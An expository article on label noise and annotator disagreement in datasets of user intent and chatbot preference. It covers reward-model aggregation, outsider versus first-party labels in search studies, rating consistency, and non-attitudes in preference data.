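# Subjective annotation and label noise in datasets of user intent and preference

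## What do intent and preference labels record, and what counts as noise?

Search engines, chatbots and recommendation systems act on guesses about what a person wants. Developers use labels to train and test these systems. An intent label is a category or short description of what a user was trying to achieve with a query, message or action. A preference label records which of two or more outputs someone judged better, or the score they gave a single output. The labels often come from people other than the user, and careful people often disagree about them. Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the quantity they ought to record, so anyone who calls a dataset noisy needs some idea of what that quantity is. It is easy to define for photographs of cats and dogs, but usually hard to define for what people want.

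*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates disagreement among annotators with a pair of chatbot answers from MultiPref, the research institute Ai2's public collection of judgements on such answers. The user asks, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer runs to 356 words and works through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The other is 53 words long and opens by saying that the choice depends on personal preference.

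The ten-word question doesn't show which answer the user wanted. The user may be standing in a shop with two boxes on the counter, and find a 356-word list a nuisance. If the birthday is a month away and the user barely knows the recipient's taste, the list is useful and the short answer is little help. The user might also have wanted only the word "gold".

### Categories, ratings and comparisons

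Intent data usually consists of messages that someone has sorted into a fixed list of categories. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced BANKING77, a much-used dataset of 13,083 customer-service queries to a bank, sorted into 77 intents. A request for help finding a lost card belongs under "card lost", while a request to use a lost card again after finding it belongs under "link to existing card", although the two messages share most of their important words. Some categories partly overlap, such as "reverted top-up" and "failed top-up".

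Categories for chatbot messages are broader. *Search Arena* (2025) has nine, and the necklace question would fit under "Recommendation", along with a request for the best laptop under $1,500. *WildSEEK* (2026) would count it as information seeking, and also has a "no request" category for greetings and incomplete text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages by topic, with "Practical Guidance" and "Seeking Information" among the most common. It also sorted them by purpose. According to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, 49% were asking, as the necklace question is, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) defines intent as the task a user is attempting, whatever the topic, and allows several intents per conversation.

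So one message can carry several correct intent labels, none of which helps to choose between 356 words and 53. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) make the general point that the same text can be ambiguous under one formulation of the task but not under another.

A rating scores one item in isolation, like the stars on a film review. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators rated each chatbot answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the annotator instead judges which of two answers is better. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, describes two scales for comparisons. A common one has five points with a tie in the middle. An early one from the AI company Anthropic had eight points and no tie, so an annotator who found both answers equally useless still had to favor one.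 Developers use ratings and comparisons to train different kinds of reward model, which score outputs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues added comparisons to HelpSteer2's existing ratings because testing the two approaches fairly required both kinds of label for the same data.

### From a prompt to a training set

MultiPref was built in the usual way. Ai2 took prompts from a variety of open resources. It recruited annotators through Prolific, a platform for paid online work, according to *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024). *ResponseRank* (2025) reports 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements on each pair: two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It puts the total number of annotators at 227, while Zhang and colleagues put it at 189. Each annotator chose an answer or a tie, marked the preference as clear or slight,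 and judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately.

The next step is aggregation, which combines several people's labels into one, most often by majority vote. *ResponseRank* used the majority labels as its test set. For training, it drew one of the four judgements at random, to imitate the common situation in which only one person sees a pair. It dropped ties, about 26% of the annotations, from both sets. HelpSteer2's makers left out pairs with high disagreement before the original release, which had about 10,000 of some 12,000 pairs. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, object that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or collapse several annotators' labels into a consensus label. In such a dataset, a pair like the necklace answers is one row with a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one.

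### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn such rows into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that A beats B to the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the long necklace answer has a score of 1.5 and the short one 0.5, the difference is 1. Since $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, the model predicts that the long answer will win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, since only the difference counts.

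Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose three of the four annotators chose the long answer. If training uses all four votes, the best-fitting score difference for this pair is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, which corresponds to a 0.75 probability of choosing the long answer. If training uses only the majority vote, the pair is recorded as a win for the long answer, and a larger difference always fits that record better. Only the other data and the limits of the model then restrict how large the difference becomes.

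A probability of 0.73 also fits very different situations. Perhaps 73% of people like long answers and the rest don't, perhaps everyone wavers and picks the long answer 73% of the time, or perhaps everyone prefers the long answer and 27% of the clicks were slips. Neither the formula nor a dataset with one vote per person can separate these cases.

### Four reasons for two different labels

The simplest reason is an annotation error, a label that its own annotator would withdraw on careful reading. For example, an annotator might mix up left and right and so click on the wrong necklace answer. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a procedure on this idea in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged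 all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written which. A label counted as an error if its annotator no longer accepted any of the reasons they had given for it. The annotators still accepted 1,712 of their own 1,933 reasons.

This definition gives odd results in some cases. One annotator held that a newspaper price "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicted a price of up to $5, then later rejected that reasoning, so the label counts as noise even though two colleagues still found the reasoning sensible. A misreading that the annotator never notices counts as a legitimate view. But the rule means outsiders don't have to decide which labels are right, and no obvious alternative does that.

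Two annotators can also differ because the request is underspecified, meaning it fits several reasonable goals. Zhang and colleagues give the example prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer is a self-description in prose, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both do what the prompt asked. In the necklace case, one annotator pictures the hurried shopper and another pictures the month of planning. They may have identical tastes, and one more sentence from the user would bring them into agreement.

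More context doesn't resolve a difference of taste. Both annotators know all about the shopper and the birthday, but they still disagree because one of them likes short answers. Xu and colleagues use the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, whether it comes from ambiguity or subjectivity. The term is useful for defending dissenting labels against deletion, but it hides a practical difference, since a chatbot can resolve only the ambiguity by asking what the user meant. Real cases can also be hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues file the necklace pair under verbosity, a matter of style, though it could easily be put under underspecification. When three of them independently sorted new examples by cause, they agreed only in part.

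Finally, an annotator may have no settled preference but still have to give a label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training chatbots on preference labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange three times. The user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted the user and offered help, and the annotator scored this 10, 50 and 100. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, meaning answers people give only because someone asked. The paper distinguishes these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and which therefore carry some information.

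Only an error is noise in the ordinary sense, because the recorded label differs from the annotator's judgement. When a request is underspecified, two differing labels can both be accurate because they record judgements about different interpretations of the request. When tastes differ, the labels accurately record the preferences of different people. When an annotator had no preference, the label may be random, but there was no true value for it to distort, and collecting more such labels won't reveal one.

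A chatbot, though, usually sends one reply. If the goal is to find "the answer this prompt should get", then every vote for the other answer departs from it, whatever the annotator's reason. It is therefore coherent to treat all four cases as noise when picking a reply. Xu and colleagues draw a comparison with a court, which must issue one binding ruling but keeps the dissenting opinions on file. The comparison suggests that the mistake is deleting the disagreement, which choosing a single reply does not require. The chatbot also doesn't always have to choose between the answers, because its one reply could be a question about who the necklace is for.

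### Whose label, and how good

Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is how far a label matches what it is supposed to measure. Labels can easily be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", while another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both can be perfectly consistent while measuring different things. Ten annotators who equate thoroughness with quality would all choose the 356-word necklace answer and would all be wrong about the shopper at the counter. *Search Arena* checked its intent categories by having annotators label 100 prompts, and found strong agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.81). That is good evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that the users would have chosen the same categories.

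The validity of a label depends heavily on who assigns it. A first-party label comes from the user whose intent or preference it describes, and a third-party label comes from anyone else, usually a paid annotator or a model. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), working on web search at Microsoft, treat the searcher's own careful feedback as the gold standard and count a third party's departure from it as an error. This definition of "error" is stricter than the one in *VariErr NLI*, because a label can be an error even if the annotator still defends it.

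Third parties have only the text they are shown. The guidelines for *WildSEEK* let annotators read the earlier turns of a conversation but not the later ones, where a user might complain that the answer missed the point. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, had a language model classify one prompt per conversation and supplied three others as context, because a prompt like "give me 10 more" means little on its own.

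The MultiPref annotators mostly judged answers to other people's questions. A vote for the short necklace answer is therefore both a first-party label of the annotator's taste and a third-party label of what the asker wanted. It can be valid as one and worthless as the other, but the dataset has only one column for both.

### Three statistical kinds of noise

Researchers who design training methods for bad labels set these questions aside and assume that every item $x$ has a true class $y$, which the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ may or may not match. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out the standard cases. Under uniform (or symmetric) noise, a label is wrong with a fixed probability $\delta$, and all the wrong classes are equally likely:

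$$P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i) = \begin{cases} 1-\delta & j=i \\ \delta/(K-1) & j \neq i \end{cases}$$

With the nine categories of *Search Arena* ($K = 9$) and $\delta = 0.08$, a true "Recommendation" keeps its label 92% of the time and is mislabeled as each of the other eight categories 1% of the time. Human annotators seem unlikely to mistake a "Recommendation" for "Creative Generation" as often as for any other category.

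With class-dependent noise, some confusions are more common than others. A table $T_{ij}$ gives the probability that an item of class $i$ ends up with label $j$, so "Recommendation" can often be mislabeled as "Guidance" and almost never as "Creative Generation". *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (Chen and Yu, 2022) gives the example of emotion labels, where annotators are more likely to confuse anger with frustration than with joy. The probabilities are still the same for every item in a class.

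In item-dependent noise, which the literature calls instance-dependent, the probability $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$ varies with the individual message as well as its true class. For example, a vague fragment is harder to classify than a request for the best laptop under $1,500, even when both belong to the same class. Chen and Yu had five expert annotators review samples from ten dialogue datasets and found item-level problems in nearly 10% of cases, against about 5% for confusion between classes. Yet most training methods at the time of the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assumed that noise doesn't depend on the item, because item-dependent noise is more realistic but harder to model.

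This difference determines whether extra annotators help. Suppose each annotator independently gets a two-way choice wrong 20% of the time. A majority of three is then wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of five about 6%. But suppose an item is misleading, such as the necklace pair when the user was the hurried shopper, and each annotator has a 60% chance of getting it wrong. A majority of three is then wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about search, that if annotators systematically misunderstand what searchers need, more labels from the same people cannot correct the error.

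All three definitions need a true $y$. If two people just like answers of different lengths, the necklace pair has no true $y$ until someone decides whose preference counts. Islam and colleagues also define a label distribution, often called a soft label, which is a set of proportions over the possible labels. Three votes for the long answer and one for the short answer are then recorded as 75% and 25%.

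## Can an outside annotator tell what a user wanted?

Most intent datasets rely on the assumption that a careful outsider can tell what a user wanted by reading their message. A direct way to test this is to ask the user too. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013) did this for web search in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*. Eleven of their colleagues, all academic scientists or PhD students, installed a Firefox plugin that logged their Google queries. From time to time, they labelled their own queries from the previous 48 hours on seven dimensions of intent, covering 605 queries in all. Four of the paper's authors then filled in the same form as outsiders, with at least two of them labelling each query.

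The table gives Cohen's kappa for both comparisons. Zero is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Dimension | Outsider and outsider (reliability) | Outsider and searcher (validity) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic (17 categories) | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Informational, navigational or transactional | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Form of result wanted (text, image, video, map) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Importance of a trustworthy source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
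| Time sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Location sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | 0.26 | 0.05 |

On six of the seven dimensions, the outsiders agreed more with each other than with the searcher. The exception is the importance of a trustworthy source, where both figures are close to chance. Agreement among outsiders reaches 0.4, the paper's threshold for moderate agreement, on four dimensions, but agreement with the searcher reaches it only on topic and location. The gap is widest for time sensitivity, where a team that measured only agreement among outsiders (0.48) could reasonably have used the labels.

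The second row uses the field's standard scheme, which sorts queries by whether a person wants to find something out, reach a particular website, or do something such as buy or download. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) reports that the searchers marked 546 of the 605 queries as informational. An outsider who wrote "informational" every time would agree with the searchers on about 90% of the queries and still get a kappa of zero. The outsiders' kappa of 0.09 therefore means that they could barely pick out the exceptions, which is what the scheme is for. It doesn't mean that they got nine queries in ten wrong.

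### Why outsiders agree with each other and still miss

When judging time sensitivity, the outsiders mostly departed from the searcher in the same direction. Their kappa with each other was 0.48, while their kappa with the searcher was 0.14. If their mistakes were independent, they should agree with each other less than with the searcher, since a mistake by either one usually breaks their agreement. With two equally common categories and equally accurate outsiders, the kappa between them would be the square of each one's kappa with the searcher, which here is $0.14^2$, or about 0.02. The real scale had four points, so 0.02 is only a rough guide, but 0.48 is far above it.

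Outside annotators can agree with each other and still misjudge what a searcher wanted, because they see the same few words and make similar assumptions about the rest. One person who typed "photosynthesis" wanted a picture, but two outsiders would both label the query "text". None of the 33 queries from searchers who wanted images contained a word like "image" or "picture", and only 2 of the 90 highly time-sensitive queries contained a word about time. Query length doesn't reliably show how specific a request is either. Sappelli and colleagues found that searchers wanted something highly specific with 331 of their queries, and 187 of those were one or two words long.

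The searchers and the outsiders may have understood the form differently, which would explain part of the gap. Searchers had to say whether they wanted something "related to a specific moment in time". Someone looking up tonight's train and someone looking up the French Revolution could both say yes, though only the first needs fresh results. The four outsiders had helped design the scheme, so they would tend to apply it alike. Kappa doesn't distinguish disagreements caused by misjudging a searcher's intent from those caused by misreading the question.

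The sample is also small and unusual. Computers and science were the most common topics, participants could leave out any query they didn't want to share, and a few people must have supplied a large part of the data (the mean was 55 queries each, with a standard deviation of 73). The exact figures may not hold for the general public. But the outsiders were researchers guessing at other researchers' queries, which a crowdworker would probably find harder.

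In *Task Behaviors During Web Search*, Russell, Tang and colleagues at Google (2009) labelled 700 search sessions themselves, then had 23 searchers label 252 days of their own sessions. They concluded that an observer has great difficulty inferring the searcher's goal, or even where one task stops and the next begins.

### Is the searcher's own label the truth?

All of these comparisons count a mismatch as the outsider's mistake. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) tests searchers without assuming that they are right. Paid assessors contributed 23,530 queries from their own Google histories. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors, who saw two sets of ten results side by side with no hint about whose query it was. In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set worse. In one of these,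 both sets began with Google's top result, but one continued with results 12 to 20 and the other with results 42 to 50.

Owners scored higher than strangers at picking the better set in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The difference was at most 0.049 on a scale from −1 to 1, but even a small difference matters when the gap in quality between the two sets is also small. One experiment compared Google's normal results with its results for the same query without the third word. Detecting that the second set was worse took 43 strangers or 24 owners. In another experiment, the researchers moved two lower-ranked results near the top, and detecting the decline took 60 people from either group.

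A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Strangers disliked it, while owners were roughly neutral, which was closer to the results from live traffic. The paper gives no details of the change, so this evidence is largely anecdotal. The other five experiments assume that Google's ranking is better on average than a damaged copy of it, which seems safe.

Chouldechova and Mease also recount earlier work by Voorhees on TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, which found that using the author of a topic as the assessor made no substantial difference to how search systems compared with one another. This is compatible with their own results, because if a stranger's mistakes lower two systems' scores about equally, the better system still scores higher, even though many individual labels are wrong.

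Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, compared crowdworkers' labels with searchers' own accounts of what they wanted, and ended up trusting neither. Crowdworkers sorted 49,919 queries from the German portal T-Online into types, with two people labeling each query. For over a week, the portal then invited people who entered any of the same queries to take a short survey about what they wanted, and 549 did. The crowdworkers and the searchers chose exactly the same types for only 11% of the surveyed queries. Searchers described 35% of these queries as attempts to reach a particular website. Crowdworkers put 68% in that category if both had to agree, and 80% if one was enough.

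Some of the searchers' answers are hard to believe, such as those from people who typed in a web address and then said they had no specific website in mind. After the researchers removed answers that contradicted the query in this way, 260 of the 549 were left. Click data also supported the crowdworkers' "navigational" labels. Both crowdworkers had chosen that label for 81% of the queries where at least 90% of clicks went to the first result.

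In the survey, searchers could say they wanted something local only if they had already said they wanted a product or service. Crowdworkers never chose "informational", which was the label for whatever they left unclassified. The 11% is therefore a poor estimate of how often strangers misread a query. The plausibility check is also awkward because it uses an outsider's reading of the query to overrule the person who typed it, even though someone who enters "eBay" may well want news about the company.

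The survey undermines the idea that asking users is enough. A searcher usually knows whether they wanted the login page, though they might describe their goal differently next week. But they may not know how a researcher divides goals into types, and they may click through the survey pop-up just to get back to their results. The user's label is still the best available evidence of their goal, but it also contains errors, so low agreement with outside annotators can come from mistakes by either the user or the annotators.

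Seventy-five queries came from more than one survey participant, and people who had typed identical words mostly reported different types of intent. Carelessness may explain some of these differences. But if two people type the same words and want different things, an outside annotator who labels the query from its words alone will be wrong about at least one of them.

### Does it help to see more?

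An outside annotator has much more to go on with a conversation than with a two-word query, which is close to the worst case. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 people brought their own questions to a chat service where 25 human agents acted as the search system, producing 1,131 usable conversations. Users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4 immediately afterwards. Nine outsiders, working in groups of three, later read full conversations and tried to rate them as the user would.

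When the outside annotators disagreed, the researchers had them reconsider their ratings over several rounds. The annotators first reread the conversation alone, then saw one another's original ratings, and finally met to discuss it. The next table tracks the ratings of whole conversations across these rounds. It reports agreement among the outside annotators as Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa that works for three or more people.

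| Stage | Agreement among outsiders | Exact match with the user |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | −0.13 | 33% |
| After rereading alone | 0.18 | 31% |
| After seeing the others' grades | 0.40 | 36% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% |

Discussion is a common way to clean up labels. Here it raised agreement from worse than chance to almost perfect, which made the labels look far more trustworthy, but their match with the user barely changed. When a more experienced assessor settled the cases instead, using the written reasons, the match was 38%. At each stage, the assessors received more information about other outsiders' opinions but none from the user.

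The low percentages probably apply to the conversations the outsiders disagreed about. When all three outsiders gave the same grade from the start, the user's grade matched it 62% of the time. Much of the remaining error was confusion between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and combining those two grades raised the match to 91%. So outsiders can usually recognize a satisfied user when they all agree that the user is satisfied.

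When two outside annotators gave one grade and the third gave another, the user agreed with the pair 48% of the time and with the third annotator 37% of the time. A majority vote would therefore have discarded the grade that matched the user's in more than a third of these cases.

Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the user's grade and the outside annotators' grade were at least two apart. The user gave the lower grade in 29 of them. The most common complaint, in eight conversations, was that answers were too short to be useful, while users in three complained that answers were too long. Others disliked a slow reply or an aggressive tone. As with the two necklace answers, a transcript doesn't reliably show what length the user wanted. In one of the 33 conversations, the user's grade was the odd one, because they gave a high grade even though their suggestions for improvement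 matched the annotators' criticisms.

People use rating scales differently, so the researchers also tried the easier question of which of two conversations the same user had liked better. Outsiders' combined grades put the two in the right order 71% of the time, both before the revisions and after the discussion.

### Guessing a particular person's preferences

Outsiders might do better if they knew something about the user. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave crowdworkers profiles of real people who had answered opinion surveys, with details such as education, location and religion. The crowdworkers had to guess which of two answers each person had chosen. Three crowdworkers judged each of 300 questions, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4 did about as well from the same profiles. On the 42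 questions where the crowdworkers felt confident, they were right 71% of the time.

The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to the profiles. Knowing that someone is a doctor tells you little about what they like to drink. This also makes the 63% hard to generalize, since a friend or longtime colleague might do far better than a stranger with a list of demographic facts.

In *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), nine annotators predicted which chatbot answers five widely known people would prefer: Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Halle Berry and Ellen DeGeneres. Annotators first had to pass a short quiz about the person or read up on them. Two annotators judged the same ten questions for each celebrity. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.17 for Biden to 0.78 for Ocasio-Cortez, with a mean of 0.49.

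None of the five celebrities supplied labels, so these figures measure only reliability. The instructions probably also raised the figures. Annotators were told to assume that people like answers that support their known views, and not to "overthink" whether someone might want to hear the other side. This makes it easier for two annotators to agree, but it also builds a guess about the celebrity into the labels. Public knowledge also goes out of date. The dataset includes DeGeneres as its vegan, but its makers note that she has since given up veganism.

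Research on emotions offers a parallel. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had six strangers label each post. Kappa between the strangers' majority label and the user's own ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Strangers who shared the user's age group, gender and race did slightly better. This is only weak evidence about intent, because an emotion isn't a goal, and a post may leave a feeling unstated, whereas a request has to state what the user wants.

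### Chatbots, coding agents and screens

Recent work uses longer and richer records, but much of the checking still compares one outsider's labels with another's. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with AI coding agents, two of its authors sorted 90 prompts into seven intents and agreed on 76% (kappa 0.71). In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators judged whether chatbot users had completed their task and agreed on 62% of the conversations, with a kappa of only 0.25. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked pairs of crowdworkers which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying, with a draw allowed. They agreed 47% of the time (kappa 0.19).

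These numbers belong in the reliability column of the first table, and validity can be far lower. It may be higher for *SWE-chat*, because a coding prompt usually gives much more detail about what the user wants than "photosynthesis" does. Low agreement is easier to interpret, because if two outsiders often disagree about whether a user finished a task, they can't both consistently match the user's own answer.

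*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) assumes that an outsider can know less. Its annotators read developers' conversations with an AI assistant and used each new message to judge whether the developer was satisfied with the previous reply. They didn't judge whether the reply was correct, because that would require fully understanding the task. If they couldn't decide after about three minutes of reading, they marked the message "Cannot Judge". This rule leaves some messages without a satisfaction label, but it also keeps some guesses that annotators would have agreed on from being recorded as labels.

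*Act2Intention* (2026) pairs sequences of actions on a phone with intentions inferred from them. Ten students rated 90 samples on whether the intention resembled a plausible goal, whether the actions could achieve it and whether it suited the user's profile. These criteria test only whether a label is sensible, and a wrong guess can meet all three. For example, someone who opens a map and looks up a restaurant may be planning dinner or checking where a friend works.

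*GUIDE* (2026) collects more direct evidence of intent by recording people who think aloud while they use software. Its instructions for labelling the intent in each video segment include both the recording and a transcript of what the person said. The final label is still someone else's summary, but it can draw on what users said about their goals as they worked, before a questionnaire asked them to choose a category.

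## Do people give the same answer about their own preferences twice?

Researchers can check how consistent a user's own labels are by asking the user the same question again. Makers of film recommenders did this long before chatbots, because inconsistent ratings limit how accurately any system can predict them.

In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had 118 people rate the same 100 films from one to five stars in three sessions. The first two sessions were at least a day apart, and the second and third at least 15 days apart. The films appeared in random order in the first and third sessions and in order of popularity in the second. The root-mean-square difference between a person's ratings of the same film in two sessions ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars, depending on which sessions were compared. If every changed rating moved by exactly one star, these figures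 would mean that 31% and 67% of ratings changed.

Ratings from the session that ordered films by popularity matched those from the other sessions best. The researchers attributed this to smaller contrasts between neighbouring films, since a film can look better or worse depending on the one before it. The first and third sessions, which were furthest apart in time, differed most. They were also the two sessions with a random order, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of time.

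In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% gave constant ratings, while about 50% used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. These shares depend on how many times people rate each trailer. Someone who gives their usual rating 80% of the time has only about a 33% chance of giving it five times in a row. Jasberg and Sizov assume that each person has a true rating and that their answers scatter around it, depending on things like mood and the interface.

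### Judging the same chatbot answers again

Comparisons of chatbot answers don't seem much steadier. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history. A model answered each query twice, once with access to personal information about the user and once without, and participants said which answer they would rather receive. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

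The other 32% include both reversals and cases where participants said the second time that the answers were about the same. Someone who answered at random, but chose "about the same" as often as participants generally did, would return to their first choice about 41% of the time, so 68% is well above chance. The gap between strong and slight preferences is less certain, since it rests on 75 judgements by ten people, but the researchers still acted on it by using only the "much better" judgements to test their models.

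The studies of outside annotators used first-party labels like these as their standard. An outsider who correctly guessed every choice the participants made the first time would still have matched only 68% of their choices the second time. The researchers had selected pairs of answers with substantial differences, so participants weren't choosing between near-duplicates.

Some judgements are much more consistent. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), academics chose between pairs of places to publish, and only 3.3% of the choices conflicted with a ranking inferred from the same person's choices. The conflicts mostly involved lower-ranked venues. This wasn't a repeat test, and fitting the ranking to the same choices makes conflicts rarer. The consistency may also come from academics having thought for years about where to publish, whereas people comparing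 two chatbot answers have only just read them.

People can also be inconsistent when taste hardly matters. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The lowest figure from the film study corresponds to an average change of 0.31 stars, if every change was exactly one star. Some of the inconsistency in film ratings therefore probably comes from the use of a rating scale itself.

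### No opinion, or an opinion formed on the spot

Some people may have no true rating for their answers to vary around. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) used surveys that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues many people switched sides, although the overall split barely moved. Answers four years apart typically matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds.

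Converse explained why people change their answers with a deliberately extreme model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and always give it, while the rest have none and choose at random each time. Suppose 20% of respondents switch sides when asked a yes-or-no question twice. People who guess evenly switch half the time, so another 20% must have guessed and happened to pick the same side twice. On this model, 40% of respondents have no opinion, but a single survey can't identify them. Converse called their answers non-attitudes, a term still in use. The model is too simple to describe everyone, and *Belief systems today* (Kinder, 2006) argued that attitudes people hold with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes.

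*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence that people construct preferences while answering. The best-known example is the preference reversal, in which people may choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. People attend more to the odds when choosing and more to the money when pricing. Slovic asked in what sense a preference exists if the order of the options depends on how people are asked.

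People who construct a preference while answering can still give the same answer every time. This happens if the question's format brings the same considerations to mind each time, and a different format might produce the opposite answer just as reliably. Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers could therefore favor different answers even if every annotator were consistent within each format, and repeating the question in the same format wouldn't reveal this.

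### Looking for missing preferences in chatbot data

Ghafouri and colleagues applied both ideas to the kind of data developers use to train chatbots. They searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice.

The first, PRISM, contains conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale adds some noise to each person's scores because it is more demanding than a simple choice.

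The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how close prompts were in meaning. They counted a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent if one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets.

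| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | Chatbot replies | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Minimum similarity (1 is identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The researchers sorted these 44 by likely cause:

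- They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. That greeting may account for three of the 25, since three scores make three pairs.
- They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
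- Four (9%) were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message.
- One (2%) was a genuine but unsettled view, about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

### How much do these cases prove?

The 57% covers only 44 pairs, which the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it isn't an estimate of how many preference labels, or even repeated labels, are non-attitudes. The researchers also had to judge from the text alone whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about them. The paper presents this pattern as support for its categories, but the pattern follows largely from the researchers' own rule. Someone could find "Hi there!" too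 cheerful, but that would hardly explain scores of both 10 and 100.

Some of the 44 may be identical replies scored side by side rather than at different times. One person gave 100 and 50 to identical copies of a reply that mentioned the investment advice they had just received. PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model at each turn after the first, so the two copies probably appeared together. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, so perhaps some people scored one copy and left the other slider near the middle.

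The 19.9% is also uncertain. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity cut-off of 0.9 but yields 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the larger set includes different replies to the same prompt, many of the score differences are expected, since people score replies to tell them apart.

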